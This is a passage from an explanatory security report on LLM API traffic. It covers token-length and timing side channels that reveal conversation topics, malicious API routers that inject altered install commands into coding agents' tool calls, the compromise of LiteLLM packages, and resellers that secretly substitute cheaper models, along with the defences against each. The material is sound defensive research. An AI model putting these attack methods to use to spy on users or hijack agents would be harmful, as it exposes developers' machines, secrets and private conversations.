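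They also tried to detect the attacks from the model's uncertainty, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked answer as more suspicious than a random normal one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Detectors trained on one type of attack averaged 87% to 95%, but a general detector for all three types reached only 59%. Even the higher figures may overstate how well the detectors spot attacks, because all the normal answers were correct and the detectors may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers instead.

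### How often it happens

There is little public evidence that criminals intercept model traffic on the network. The Emlog Pro, Coder, Claude Code and OpenClaw records describe flaws that people found and reported, not thefts from customers. Evidence of stolen keys is much stronger, as the exposed Gemini keys and Unit 42's cases show.

Attackers also break into the machines where TLS ends. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attacks on exposed servers running LiteLLM, an open-source router, in which the intruders collected credentials. The security company Wiz recorded live attacks of the same kind on decoy servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (November 2026) reported that the researcher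 HD Moore had planted two million traps in prompts and uncovered hacked providers and thefts of cloud keys.

The difference in effort probably explains much of the pattern. To intercept traffic, an attacker has to get close to a particular victim or manipulate internet routing, while someone looking for leaked keys or exposed servers can search the whole internet remotely. But interception is also harder to detect. A customer whose key is stolen often can't tell whether the thief got it from a code repository, an infected laptop or a network link, so some thefts that look like leaks may have started with interception. Such cases would have to be very common to change the comparison, and if they were, incident reports would probably show some trace of them by now.

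### Which defences help

Strict certificate checking takes almost no effort, because standard network libraries do it unless a developer turns it off. Developers can test it by pointing the client at a server with a self-signed certificate and confirming that the client refuses to connect. The Coder flaw shows why a company should repeat the test on every link that carries prompts, including those inside its own network.

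Certificate Transparency helps expose false certificates. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in searchable public logs that nobody can alter undetected. Major browsers have required this since 2018, so a provider that watches the logs can discover that someone else has obtained a certificate for its domain. But most API clients aren't browsers and don't check whether a certificate was logged. They would accept an unlogged false certificate, and even a logged one could work for hours before the provider noticed and reacted.

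With pinning, the client stores the provider's expected key, or the authority expected to sign its certificate, and rejects anything else. This defeats a rogue root or a certificate issued by mistake. Pinning doesn't help against a changed base URL unless the client applies the pin to whatever address its settings contain. If the provider changes its key or authority without warning, every pinned client stops working until its owner updates it. Storing a backup key helps only if the provider commits to it in advance. Pinned clients also fail behind corporate inspection. AEGIS avoids most of these problems because the client pins a component whose code it has just verified, but an ordinary customer has no such arrangement with a provider.

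Anthropic offers a milder option for Claude Code, a setting that limits the tool to its bundled root certificates and excludes any added to the operating system. A certificate that a public authority issued by mistake would still work.

Mutual TLS makes the client prove its identity as well. During the handshake, the client presents its own certificate and signs the exchange with a private key that never leaves its machine. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, any organisation that uses OpenAI's API can require this in addition to the usual API key. An attacker who captures the API key then can't use it on its own. The attacker also can't pass requests on to OpenAI unnoticed, because that would require the client's signature on a new handshake. But a client that accepts false server certificates would still send its prompts to the attacker, who could return made-up answers.

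Customers who use OpenAI's mutual TLS have to send their requests to separate addresses and replace certificates before they expire. OpenAI doesn't check lists of revoked certificates, so a customer whose certificate is stolen has to respond by changing its own settings. OpenAI still calls the feature a beta in its help centre, but not in its developer guide. xAI offers the same protection to enterprise customers on request (*mTLS Authentication*).

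Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes API keys that expire after as little as three hours. It also describes Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the cloud platform it already runs on and receives a temporary token. An attacker could spend $80 a minute on Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's top tier, so a stolen three-hour key could still cost its owner $14,400. An attacker who remains on the connection can also collect each new token as it arrives.

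A credential bound to the client is useless to anyone who lacks the client's private key. OpenAI comes close to this, since it can exchange a client certificate for a token that lasts at most an hour, and requests with that token also need a client certificate. But OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* states that the token isn't tied to a particular certificate, so a thief could use it with any other certificate that the customer's settings accept. The token would still be much harder to misuse than an ordinary key, because the thief would also need a stolen certificate and its private key.

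Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud can sign each request with a method AWS calls SigV4. The client uses its secret key to compute a signature over the request and the time, then sends the signature instead of the key. An interceptor could read the prompt and perhaps resend the same request for a few minutes, but couldn't sign a new one.

| | OpenAI API | Claude API |
|---|---|---|
| Client certificate | Optional, on top of the key or token | Not among the three listed ways to authenticate |
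| Short-lived credentials | Tokens of up to one hour | Federated tokens; keys that expire after three hours or more |
| Credential useless without the client's private key | Nearly, if the customer requires client certificates | Signed requests through AWS |
| Restriction to approved network addresses | Yes | Yes |

A list of approved network addresses stops most thieves who try to use a stolen key from somewhere else, but OpenAI warns that such a list doesn't prevent every misuse. It is weakest against someone who intercepts traffic inside the customer's office, because that attacker's requests may reach the provider from the same public address as the customer's.

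The best protection against a changed base URL is to keep the address out of files that strangers can edit. A company can set it centrally and allow the client to connect only to approved servers. Anthropic has partly done something similar for Claude Code's proxy and certificate settings. In some sessions of its desktop app, Claude Code ignores such settings from a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't redirect the connection. In other local sessions, where the user has signed in through claude.ai, any settings file can still change most of these settings.

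## What can an eavesdropper learn from encrypted model traffic?

TLS leaves the size and timing of messages visible. When a model streams its answer one token at a time, both closely reflect the text. A passive observer can use them to guess the topic of a conversation and sometimes the wording of an answer, without breaking the encryption or leaving a trace.

### From packet sizes to token lengths

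The ciphers that modern TLS uses can encrypt data of any length without rounding it up, so

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If a provider sends an answer in one piece, an eavesdropper can learn only the answer's total length. Providers that stream answers often send each token in its own message, with a fixed amount of formatting around it, so the size of each message reveals how many characters the token has.

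Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives sizes from a real answer about Portugal. The packet that carried "Port" was 95 bytes long, and the packet that carried "ug" was 93. Subtracting four characters from 95, or two from 93, leaves 91 bytes of overhead. If the answer continued "Portugal is a southern European country" with the same overhead, an observer could work out these lengths:

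| Packet size (bytes) | 95 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size minus 91 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Token (hidden from the observer) | Port | ug | al | is | a | southern | European | country |

From "is" onwards, each token includes the space before the word. The observer can learn the overhead by using the service as an ordinary customer. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token. The difference in size between their successive messages gives the new token's length.

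### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Many sentences fit the same word lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes nearly 800,000 combinations.

The researchers narrowed down the possible texts by training language models to translate sequences of token lengths into English. The training data was GPT-4's answers to about 570,000 questions. This worked because chatbots repeat stock phrases, especially in their opening sentences. One model predicted the first segment of a response, and another predicted each later segment using the previous prediction as context. Tokens one character long are almost always punctuation, so the researchers could tell roughly where each segment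 ended.

On 10,000 test answers, the attack inferred the topic of 53% of opening segments and reconstructed 27% almost exactly. For whole answers, the figures were 38% and 9%. A topic counted as inferred if the guess was similar enough to the original that most people in a survey would consider the topic exposed. This standard was generous, since one success turned a sentence about alcohol's effect on liver function into one about its effect on sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about alcohol but got the medical problem wrong. On subjects outside the training data, the success rate for opening segments fell from 53% to 28%.

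Real traffic could be harder to read. OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, which cut the success rate to 18%. Cloudflare reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also noted that an attacker cannot check whether a guess is right.

Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding a field of random length to every streamed message, both in its own model service and in its AI Gateway, which forwards requests to other providers. According to Weiss and colleagues, most of the companies they contacted patched their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not replied after six weeks.

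### Whisper Leak

An attacker doesn't need to reconstruct any sentences to detect that someone is discussing a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained classifiers to tell from encrypted traffic whether a user was asking if money laundering is legal. They tested 28 models through the providers' streaming APIs.

They sent each model 100 phrasings of the money-laundering question, 100 times each, and 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, for a total of up to 21,716 queries. They inserted extra spaces at random to make each query unique, so that caching would not distort the timings.

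The classifiers received the sizes of the encrypted records, the gaps between their arrival times, or both. The researchers compared three types: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step; and DistilBERT, a small language model that they adapted to process sizes and gaps as if they were words. In each of five trials, they reserved 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

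They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision and recall are

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all conversations on the target topic

Setting a classifier to flag more conversations raises its recall but usually lowers its precision. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while random guessing scores the share of conversations on the topic, which was about half in these tests.

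With the best combination of classifier and data for each model, the attack scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. (The paper's table of results doesn't support the claim in its text that 17 exceeded 98%.) Sizes usually revealed more than timings. On Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timings alone. The way a provider serves a model also matters. The attack scored 98.6% on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI and 93.4% through Microsoft.

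McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what precision would be if unrelated conversations outnumbered those on the target topic by 10,000 to one. The table gives their estimates for eight of the models.

| Model and provider | Tokens per message | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
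| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

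In all, 17 models had an estimated precision of 100% at 20% recall, and eight of them still had it at 50% recall.

### Could a government scan everyone's traffic?

As with filters for costly prompts, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when the target is rare. If a fraction π of conversations is on the topic, the classifier's recall is R, and it wrongly flags a share F of unrelated conversations (the false-positive rate), then

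precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an internet provider scans a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering. A classifier with 20% recall finds 20 of them. If it also flags one unrelated conversation in 2,343, it raises about 427 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct. Half of its alarms would be correct if it wrongly flagged only about one unrelated conversation in 50,000.

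The Whisper Leak tests were too small to measure such a low rate. The 10.5% precision in the table is what a single false alarm would produce at 50% recall among about 2,343 unrelated test conversations, a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of that size. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.13%, or about 1,280 false alarms per million conversations, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to about 1.5%.

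Microsoft says in its public summary of the research that the 100% figure means no false alarms, but adds that the estimates are projections limited by the data. The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the target. Real traffic would include questions about tax evasion or banking rules, and the answers to those probably resemble answers about money laundering much more closely.

The attack is much more useful against someone already under suspicion. If one in ten of that person's conversations concerns the topic, the same classifier, with 20% recall and one false alarm per 2,343 unrelated conversations, would be right about 98% of the conversations it flags. Even without a suspect in mind, a government might use the attack if it were willing to question 447 people to find 20. In a larger experiment with 121,111 conversations on GPT-4o, accuracy kept improving as the training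 set grew.

### Timing leaks from speculative decoding

Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, which it replaces with its own. The answer advances by at least four tokens in a pass if the large model accepts four drafted tokens, but by only one if it rejects the first. Predictable text is easier to draft correctly, so it arrives faster than unusual text.

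Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that a passive observer can exploit differences in response timing. On open-source systems, they identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell particular messages apart or infer the user's language. The attack uses only timings, so hiding token lengths didn't stop it.

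The paper also tests an active attacker, who can insert text into the victim's prompts and time the replies but can't read them. On open-source systems, this attacker recovered phone numbers and credit card numbers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model might be in this position, but few other attackers would be.

Speculative decoding also affects packet sizes if the server sends all the tokens from one pass together. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) compared packet sizes with packet timings on a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. They tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. They succeeded 77.6% of the time using sizes and 14.4% using timings, which are blurred by network delays. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. When the model's answers were more random, the accuracy from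 sizes fell to 24%. In separate tests on three other systems, the attack identified at most 40% of the questions after the researchers had reworded them.

Someone with an ordinary account can also exploit speculation to extract stored text. One of these systems, REST, drafts tokens by looking up phrases in a stored collection of text. When several tokens arrive together, the user knows that the phrase is in the collection. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. Such a leak would be serious if the collection contained private conversations.

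### Shared prompt caches

When two requests begin with the same text, a provider can reuse the KV cache from the first and skip that part of the prefill for the second, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests to detect prompt caches shared between users at seven API providers, including OpenAI. The attacker times only their own requests, so they don't need access to the victim's network. But they have to guess the victim's text, which is realistic for a standard form with one unknown entry but not for a long, original letter. Each guess also goes into the cache, so the attacker would learn nothing by repeating it soon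 afterwards.

Most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). But when a router sends all its customers' requests through one account, those customers may still share a cache. Fahey investigated this possible weakness at OpenRouter.

| Attack | What the attacker measures | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing answers | Sizes of the victim's packets | A position on the network |
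| Classifying topics | Sizes and timings of the victim's packets | A position on the network |
| Speculative decoding, passive | Timings or sizes of the victim's packets | A position on the network |
| Speculative decoding, active | Timings of replies to the victim's prompts | Control of part of the prompt and a view of the timings |
| Extracting stored phrases | Groups of tokens in the attacker's own replies | An API account |
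| Probing a shared cache | Delay before the attacker's own replies | An API account |

The network attacks usually require an account as well, because the attacker has to collect examples to train on.

### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Random padding adds a string of varying length to each message. It causes no noticeable delay, and the client can ignore the extra field. In a test by McDonald and Bar Or on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, padding reduced a classifier's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. But in the main experiment, the same type of classifier scored only 91.3% on that model without padding, so the difference between the two rounds of data collection was larger than the measured benefit of padding.

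Microsoft says padding on its Azure cloud reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. That is plausible for mass surveillance, since a similar AUPRC in the main experiment corresponded to 1.5% precision at 20% recall. The claim is less reassuring for someone under individual surveillance. Padding also leaves the timings and the number of messages unchanged.

Padding every message to the same size hides the original sizes completely. Wei and colleagues padded the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes, which reduced their attack to chance level but multiplied the amount of text by 230. Random padding of up to 48 bytes multiplied the text by at most 8.7 and brought the attack close to chance on two systems, but the attack was still 27% accurate on REST. The factor of 230 overstates the effect on total bandwidth because it ignores the formatting around each token. With Cloudflare's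 91 bytes of overhead, an average packet would grow from about 95 bytes to 1,115, or roughly 12 times. A 1,000-token answer would then take about 1.1 megabytes, which is little for one user but a lot for a provider that serves millions of users.

Batching sends several tokens in one message. This saves bandwidth because the tokens share one set of formatting, but in a batch of five, the first token has to wait for the fifth. At 80 tokens per second, that wait is 50 milliseconds, which few people would notice. In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but the attack's score against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only fell from 98.2% to 94.8%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% against them. Larger batches help more, but users would see the text arrive in noticeable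 jumps. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 passes, the accuracy of their attack fell from 65% to 9% on one system, though only from 100% to 52% on REST.

Injected packets are dummy messages that the server sends at random times between the real ones. They don't delay the answer, but they double or triple the traffic. In simulations, they lowered the attack's AUPRC against GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score against Grok 3 mini fell from 90% to 72%, but its score against Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't fall.

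Turning off streaming hides the size and timing of individual tokens from an eavesdropper and needs no extra bandwidth. However, a chatbot user then sees nothing until the answer is complete, which takes just over six seconds for 500 tokens at 80 tokens per second. The developer of a program that processes documents overnight has little reason to leave streaming on. Even without streaming, an eavesdropper can still learn the response's total length and duration. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which the total response time helped reveal the language a model was translating into.

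Microsoft also suggests using a VPN on untrusted networks. A VPN hides the model provider's address from the local network, but packet sizes and timings can still be visible, and the VPN company can observe the traffic as it leaves the VPN. Routers that run in protected hardware also leave sizes and timings visible.

### Which providers responded, and what still leaks

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random string in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral uses one called "p". Other providers, which the paper doesn't name, declined to make changes or didn't reply. McDonald and Bar Or also tested models from Anthropic, Google, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but didn't list these companies among those that had deployed fixes by November 2025. Some of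 them already sent tokens in batches, probably for efficiency rather than privacy.

OpenAI responded to the token-length attack in 2024, but its API was still highly vulnerable in the Whisper Leak tests. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *NetEcho* that OpenAI and other companies had padded the traffic of their web chatbots but not of their APIs, which probably explains the vulnerability. They also write that only Cloudflare claimed to pad API traffic. This conflicts with OpenAI's August fix, but they may have examined OpenAI's API before that change.

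Zhang and colleagues also found that chatbots other companies build on these APIs can leak information even if the provider pads or batches its output. The company's server often unpacks that output and streams it to the user one token at a time, which recreates the leak on the user's network. When they tried to identify which of ten topics a medical conversation concerned, they succeeded 73% of the time on traffic from the GPT-4o API and 92% of the time on traffic from a chatbot built on it. Of the seven common arrangements they examined, only the large vendors' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had full protection.

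Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed whole conversations. The attacker collects sample conversations from the same application, finds those whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and has a language model use them to guess the victim's conversation. The attacker then sends the guesses through the application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and refines the guesses. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. Their medical prompts all asked which disease on a list matched a set of symptoms, so the attack would probably recover much less from an open-ended chat.

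The newest tests cover a wider range of targets, but under laboratory conditions. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models on their own server. They used only the response traffic to sort prompts into six categories, such as code and summarisation, and were right 67.4% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 76.7%), compared with 16.7% for guessing. The data came from only 60 different prompts, and the attacker knew that every prompt belonged to one of the six categories, which an observer of real traffic would not know.

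They also recorded groups of AI agents working together on ten types of task, including bug fixing and contract analysis. Using the full traffic data, they could identify the type of task about 86% of the time. With size information removed, they could still identify it 54% to 59% of the time from the remaining patterns, such as the timing and order of messages, compared with 10% for guessing. Padding would therefore not be enough to hide the agents' task. The operator would also have to disguise the timing of calls to the model by delaying some or adding fake ones, which would slow the work or raise the bill.

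## What can a third-party API router do to the traffic it carries?

A router can read and change the text it carries, whereas an eavesdropper has to guess at it from the sizes and timing of packets. In 2026, researchers caught nine routers inserting malicious code into the answers that coding agents received. Someone also used credentials that the researchers had planted in traffic sent through 17 routers. Attackers have also broken into routers run by honest operators.

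### Why customers use routers

Most customers use routers for ordinary reasons. Companies run the router LiteLLM to manage their keys and costs in one place and to change suppliers without rewriting their software, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. Others buy from grey-market resellers to save money or get around regional restrictions.

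*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM's ready-made server image. OpenRouter, a large commercial service, offers over 400 models from more than 60 providers.

The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, and a second one begins there. The router therefore has every prompt, document, tool result and answer in plaintext, even when both connections are secure.

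### How an altered command reaches a developer's machine

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that lacks a library. The agent sends the request through a router, and the model answers with a tool call containing a command to install the library. A malicious router changes the library's name in the command to a similar name under which the attacker has published a package, then forwards the answer to the agent.

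The agent receives a correctly formed call to a tool it has, so it runs the command. The attacker's package then runs with the developer's permissions and can read their files and saved passwords. The text around the command still describes the original repair. The model can't be relied on to detect the change in the next round, because the router also controls the conversation history sent to the model.

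A router can replace a download address or a package name in a command. A changed package name is harder to spot because the command still uses the official package registry.

Copying secrets is even easier, because a router can save any passwords in an agent's requests without changing the traffic. The customer can't see that it has done so.

### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought the paid ones from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected the free ones from public communities.

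*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes how researchers tested the routers. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code could do little harm. The agent's tasks involved running shell commands, installing packages and changing files. The researchers executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, files and processes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had changed a tool call to use a command or package that an attacker controlled.

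They also let the routers see working AWS credentials and a cryptocurrency key, planted only to reveal whether anyone would use them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

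The stolen cryptocurrency was worth less than $50. The two routers that misbehaved only under certain conditions are more worrying. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered calls only for projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was in "YOLO mode", which lets it run commands without asking the user.

The table does not show that paid routers are safer. The injection rate was 3.6% among paid routers (1 of 28) and 2% among free ones (8 of 400). With so few paid routers, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The lack of credential theft among them is also weak evidence. If planted credentials were used as often after passing through paid routers as through free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no cases about 30% of the time.

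These rates don't describe established commercial gateways. Liu, Shou and colleagues sampled cheap routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs, sub2api and new-api. They left out enterprise and invitation-only services, and they mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but didn't test either. A company with a public name, contracts and large customers has much more to lose by tampering, though it has the same technical ability.

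Even for the routers in the sample, the counts are probably too low. A router might have conditions that the tests never met, and a thief who saved a planted credential without using it would have gone unnoticed. Random tampering is also hard to catch. If a router alters a fraction f of tool calls, then

chance that n test calls all look clean = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a router tampers with 1% of calls at random, 100 test calls would all look clean 37% of the time. A customer would need about 300 test calls for a 95% chance of catching it. A router that tampers only with particular projects could pass any number of tests run on other projects.

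### Routers behind routers

A customer may be using several routers without knowing it. In an example Crosley takes from the paper, a developer buys access from a Taobao reseller, which gets it from a larger aggregator, which sends the requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but everyone in the chain can read and change the traffic. If three routers in a row each had the 2% injection rate of the free sample, the chance that at least one injects code would be 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

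Liu, Shou and colleagues ran two experiments that show how traffic ends up in such chains. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where router operators gather. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, some of them in more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether the traffic came from a router operator, someone unconnected with routers or a longer chain.

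In the second experiment, the researchers set up decoy routers with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these were probably automated scans, but some visitors connected the decoys to working routes. About two billion tokens of other people's traffic then passed through the decoys, including 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The researchers found 99 different credentials in this traffic.

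The researchers could have inserted commands into any of the 440 sessions, and 401 of those (91%) were running commands without the user's approval. This is strong evidence that real developers were sending unprotected sessions through machines they didn't know about. The 91% figure may not apply to Codex users in general, since people who use the cheapest routes may also be unusually careless about permissions. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

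### Would a coding agent stop the command?

A malicious router can easily deliver an altered command to an agent. Liu, Shou and colleagues built one and sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw). Whether the router replaced a command or a package, at least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a valid form. None of the programs checked whether the answer had changed on the way. The test measured only delivery, so a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have blocked the command.

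Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls, ranging from stealing passwords to inserting bugs, and placed each one in recorded sessions of three real programming tasks. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with four injection methods. The simplest replaced the model's whole answer, and another kept the answer and added the malicious call. The third also rewrote the explanation to match the call. The most elaborate had a model generate a new answer that included the call, so nothing showed where it had been inserted. The agents blocked none of the calls in 19,200 runs.

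Stricter settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading files, but it does so only by instructing the model. A call that the router inserts never passes through the model, so it runs anyway. Some agents have an automatic reviewer that checks commands, but the reviewer's requests went through the same malicious router.

Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks the user to approve commands, because they wanted to test automatic behaviour. Their result therefore doesn't show whether human approval helps. A careful developer might refuse a strange command, although a malicious command with a plausible explanation would be harder to spot.

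The developer may also not notice the damage afterwards, because most tasks would still end much as usual. In a separate test with four models, one injected call lowered the share of tasks that Claude Code completed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

### When attackers take over an honest router

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the registry from which Python programmers download packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the project's normal release process, probably with credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

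LiteLLM version 1.82.7 did no harm until a program loaded it. Version 1.82.8 was worse because installing it was enough to trigger the theft (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned the versions of its components.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were available on PyPI. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert from Britain's National Health Service, PyPI blocked them at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's own notice warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00, so the shorter figure isn't a safe guide for customers.

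*Your Agent Is Mine* presents this incident as an example of large-scale tool-call injection, but LiteLLM's account describes only the theft of stored secrets. Malicious code inside the router could have altered answers, though the account doesn't mention this. The paper also attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of a private one with the same name, but LiteLLM's evidence points to a hijacked publishing account.

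Flaws in LiteLLM's own code, including one in its API key check, gave attackers further ways in. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* explains that LiteLLM inserted the key a caller supplied directly into a database query. Someone without an account could send a "key" that changed the query, allowing them to read and perhaps modify the router's database. On 8 May, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used and gave federal agencies three days to act. According to Dholakia and Jaffer in *Security Update*, LiteLLM had learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme and released a fix before publishing the details.

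A second flaw let any user with a key run commands on the router's machine. LiteLLM let users test a new tool server before saving it, and the test feature accepted a command to start that server. Fixed versions had been available since April, but CISA confirmed in June that attackers were using the flaw (The Hacker News, 2026).

After the March incident, LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 as a new, safe version, but it had both flaws. LiteLLM had also checked releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and listed those free of the malware as safe. All the listed releases had the command flaw, and those from 1.81.16 onwards also had the database flaw. Customers who followed the March advice were protected against the malware but had to update again within weeks.

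OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) describes a later flaw that could, under certain conditions, let someone without an account reach the router's management functions. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes another that let any user make the router send a request, with its own provider key attached, to a server the user chose. That flaw has a severity score of only 6.5 out of 10, but someone with a restricted key, such as an intern, could use it to obtain the company's main key.

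Routers attract attackers because they hold many secrets. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports a chain of flaws that led from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. An attacker with that control could take the administrator's key, the database password, the key that decrypts stored credentials and the keys for every provider the company used.

The attacks have continued, and *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy LiteLLM server that recorded attempts to make it run a program for collecting credentials, including those in several companies' password vaults. The program was designed to send any credentials it found back in the server's normal reply, so a company that watches only for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft. The decoy never ran the program, so its records show what the attackers wanted but not how often they succeeded elsewhere.

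### Cheaper models and inflated bills

A dishonest router operator can also cheat customers without attacking their machines, by secretly substituting a cheaper model. Suppose a reseller offers Claude Fable 5.2 at half price. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 4.8 cents at Anthropic's list price, so the customer pays 2.4 cents. A reseller that pays the list price loses 2.4 cents. If it secretly uses Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the request costs it 0.6 cents and it makes 1.8 cents.

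The best evidence of model substitution comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models, which it calls shadow APIs. The study found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and examined three closely. These three failed about 46% of the tests meant to identify the model behind them, and their performance differed from the official API's by as much as 47%. Three services are too few to estimate how common substitution is, but the results suggest that some published research reports results from a different model than the one it names.

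A company that serves something other than the advertised model is deceiving its customers only if it knows about the difference. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the models Meta had published, and the output of 11 differed measurably. Such differences can arise when a company compresses a model to run it at lower cost, or sets it up incorrectly.

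Customers can test for substitution by sending the same prompts to the router and to the official API many times and comparing the answers. This costs money and requires access to the official API, and some customers use a router because it lets them do without that access. A router could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the real model.

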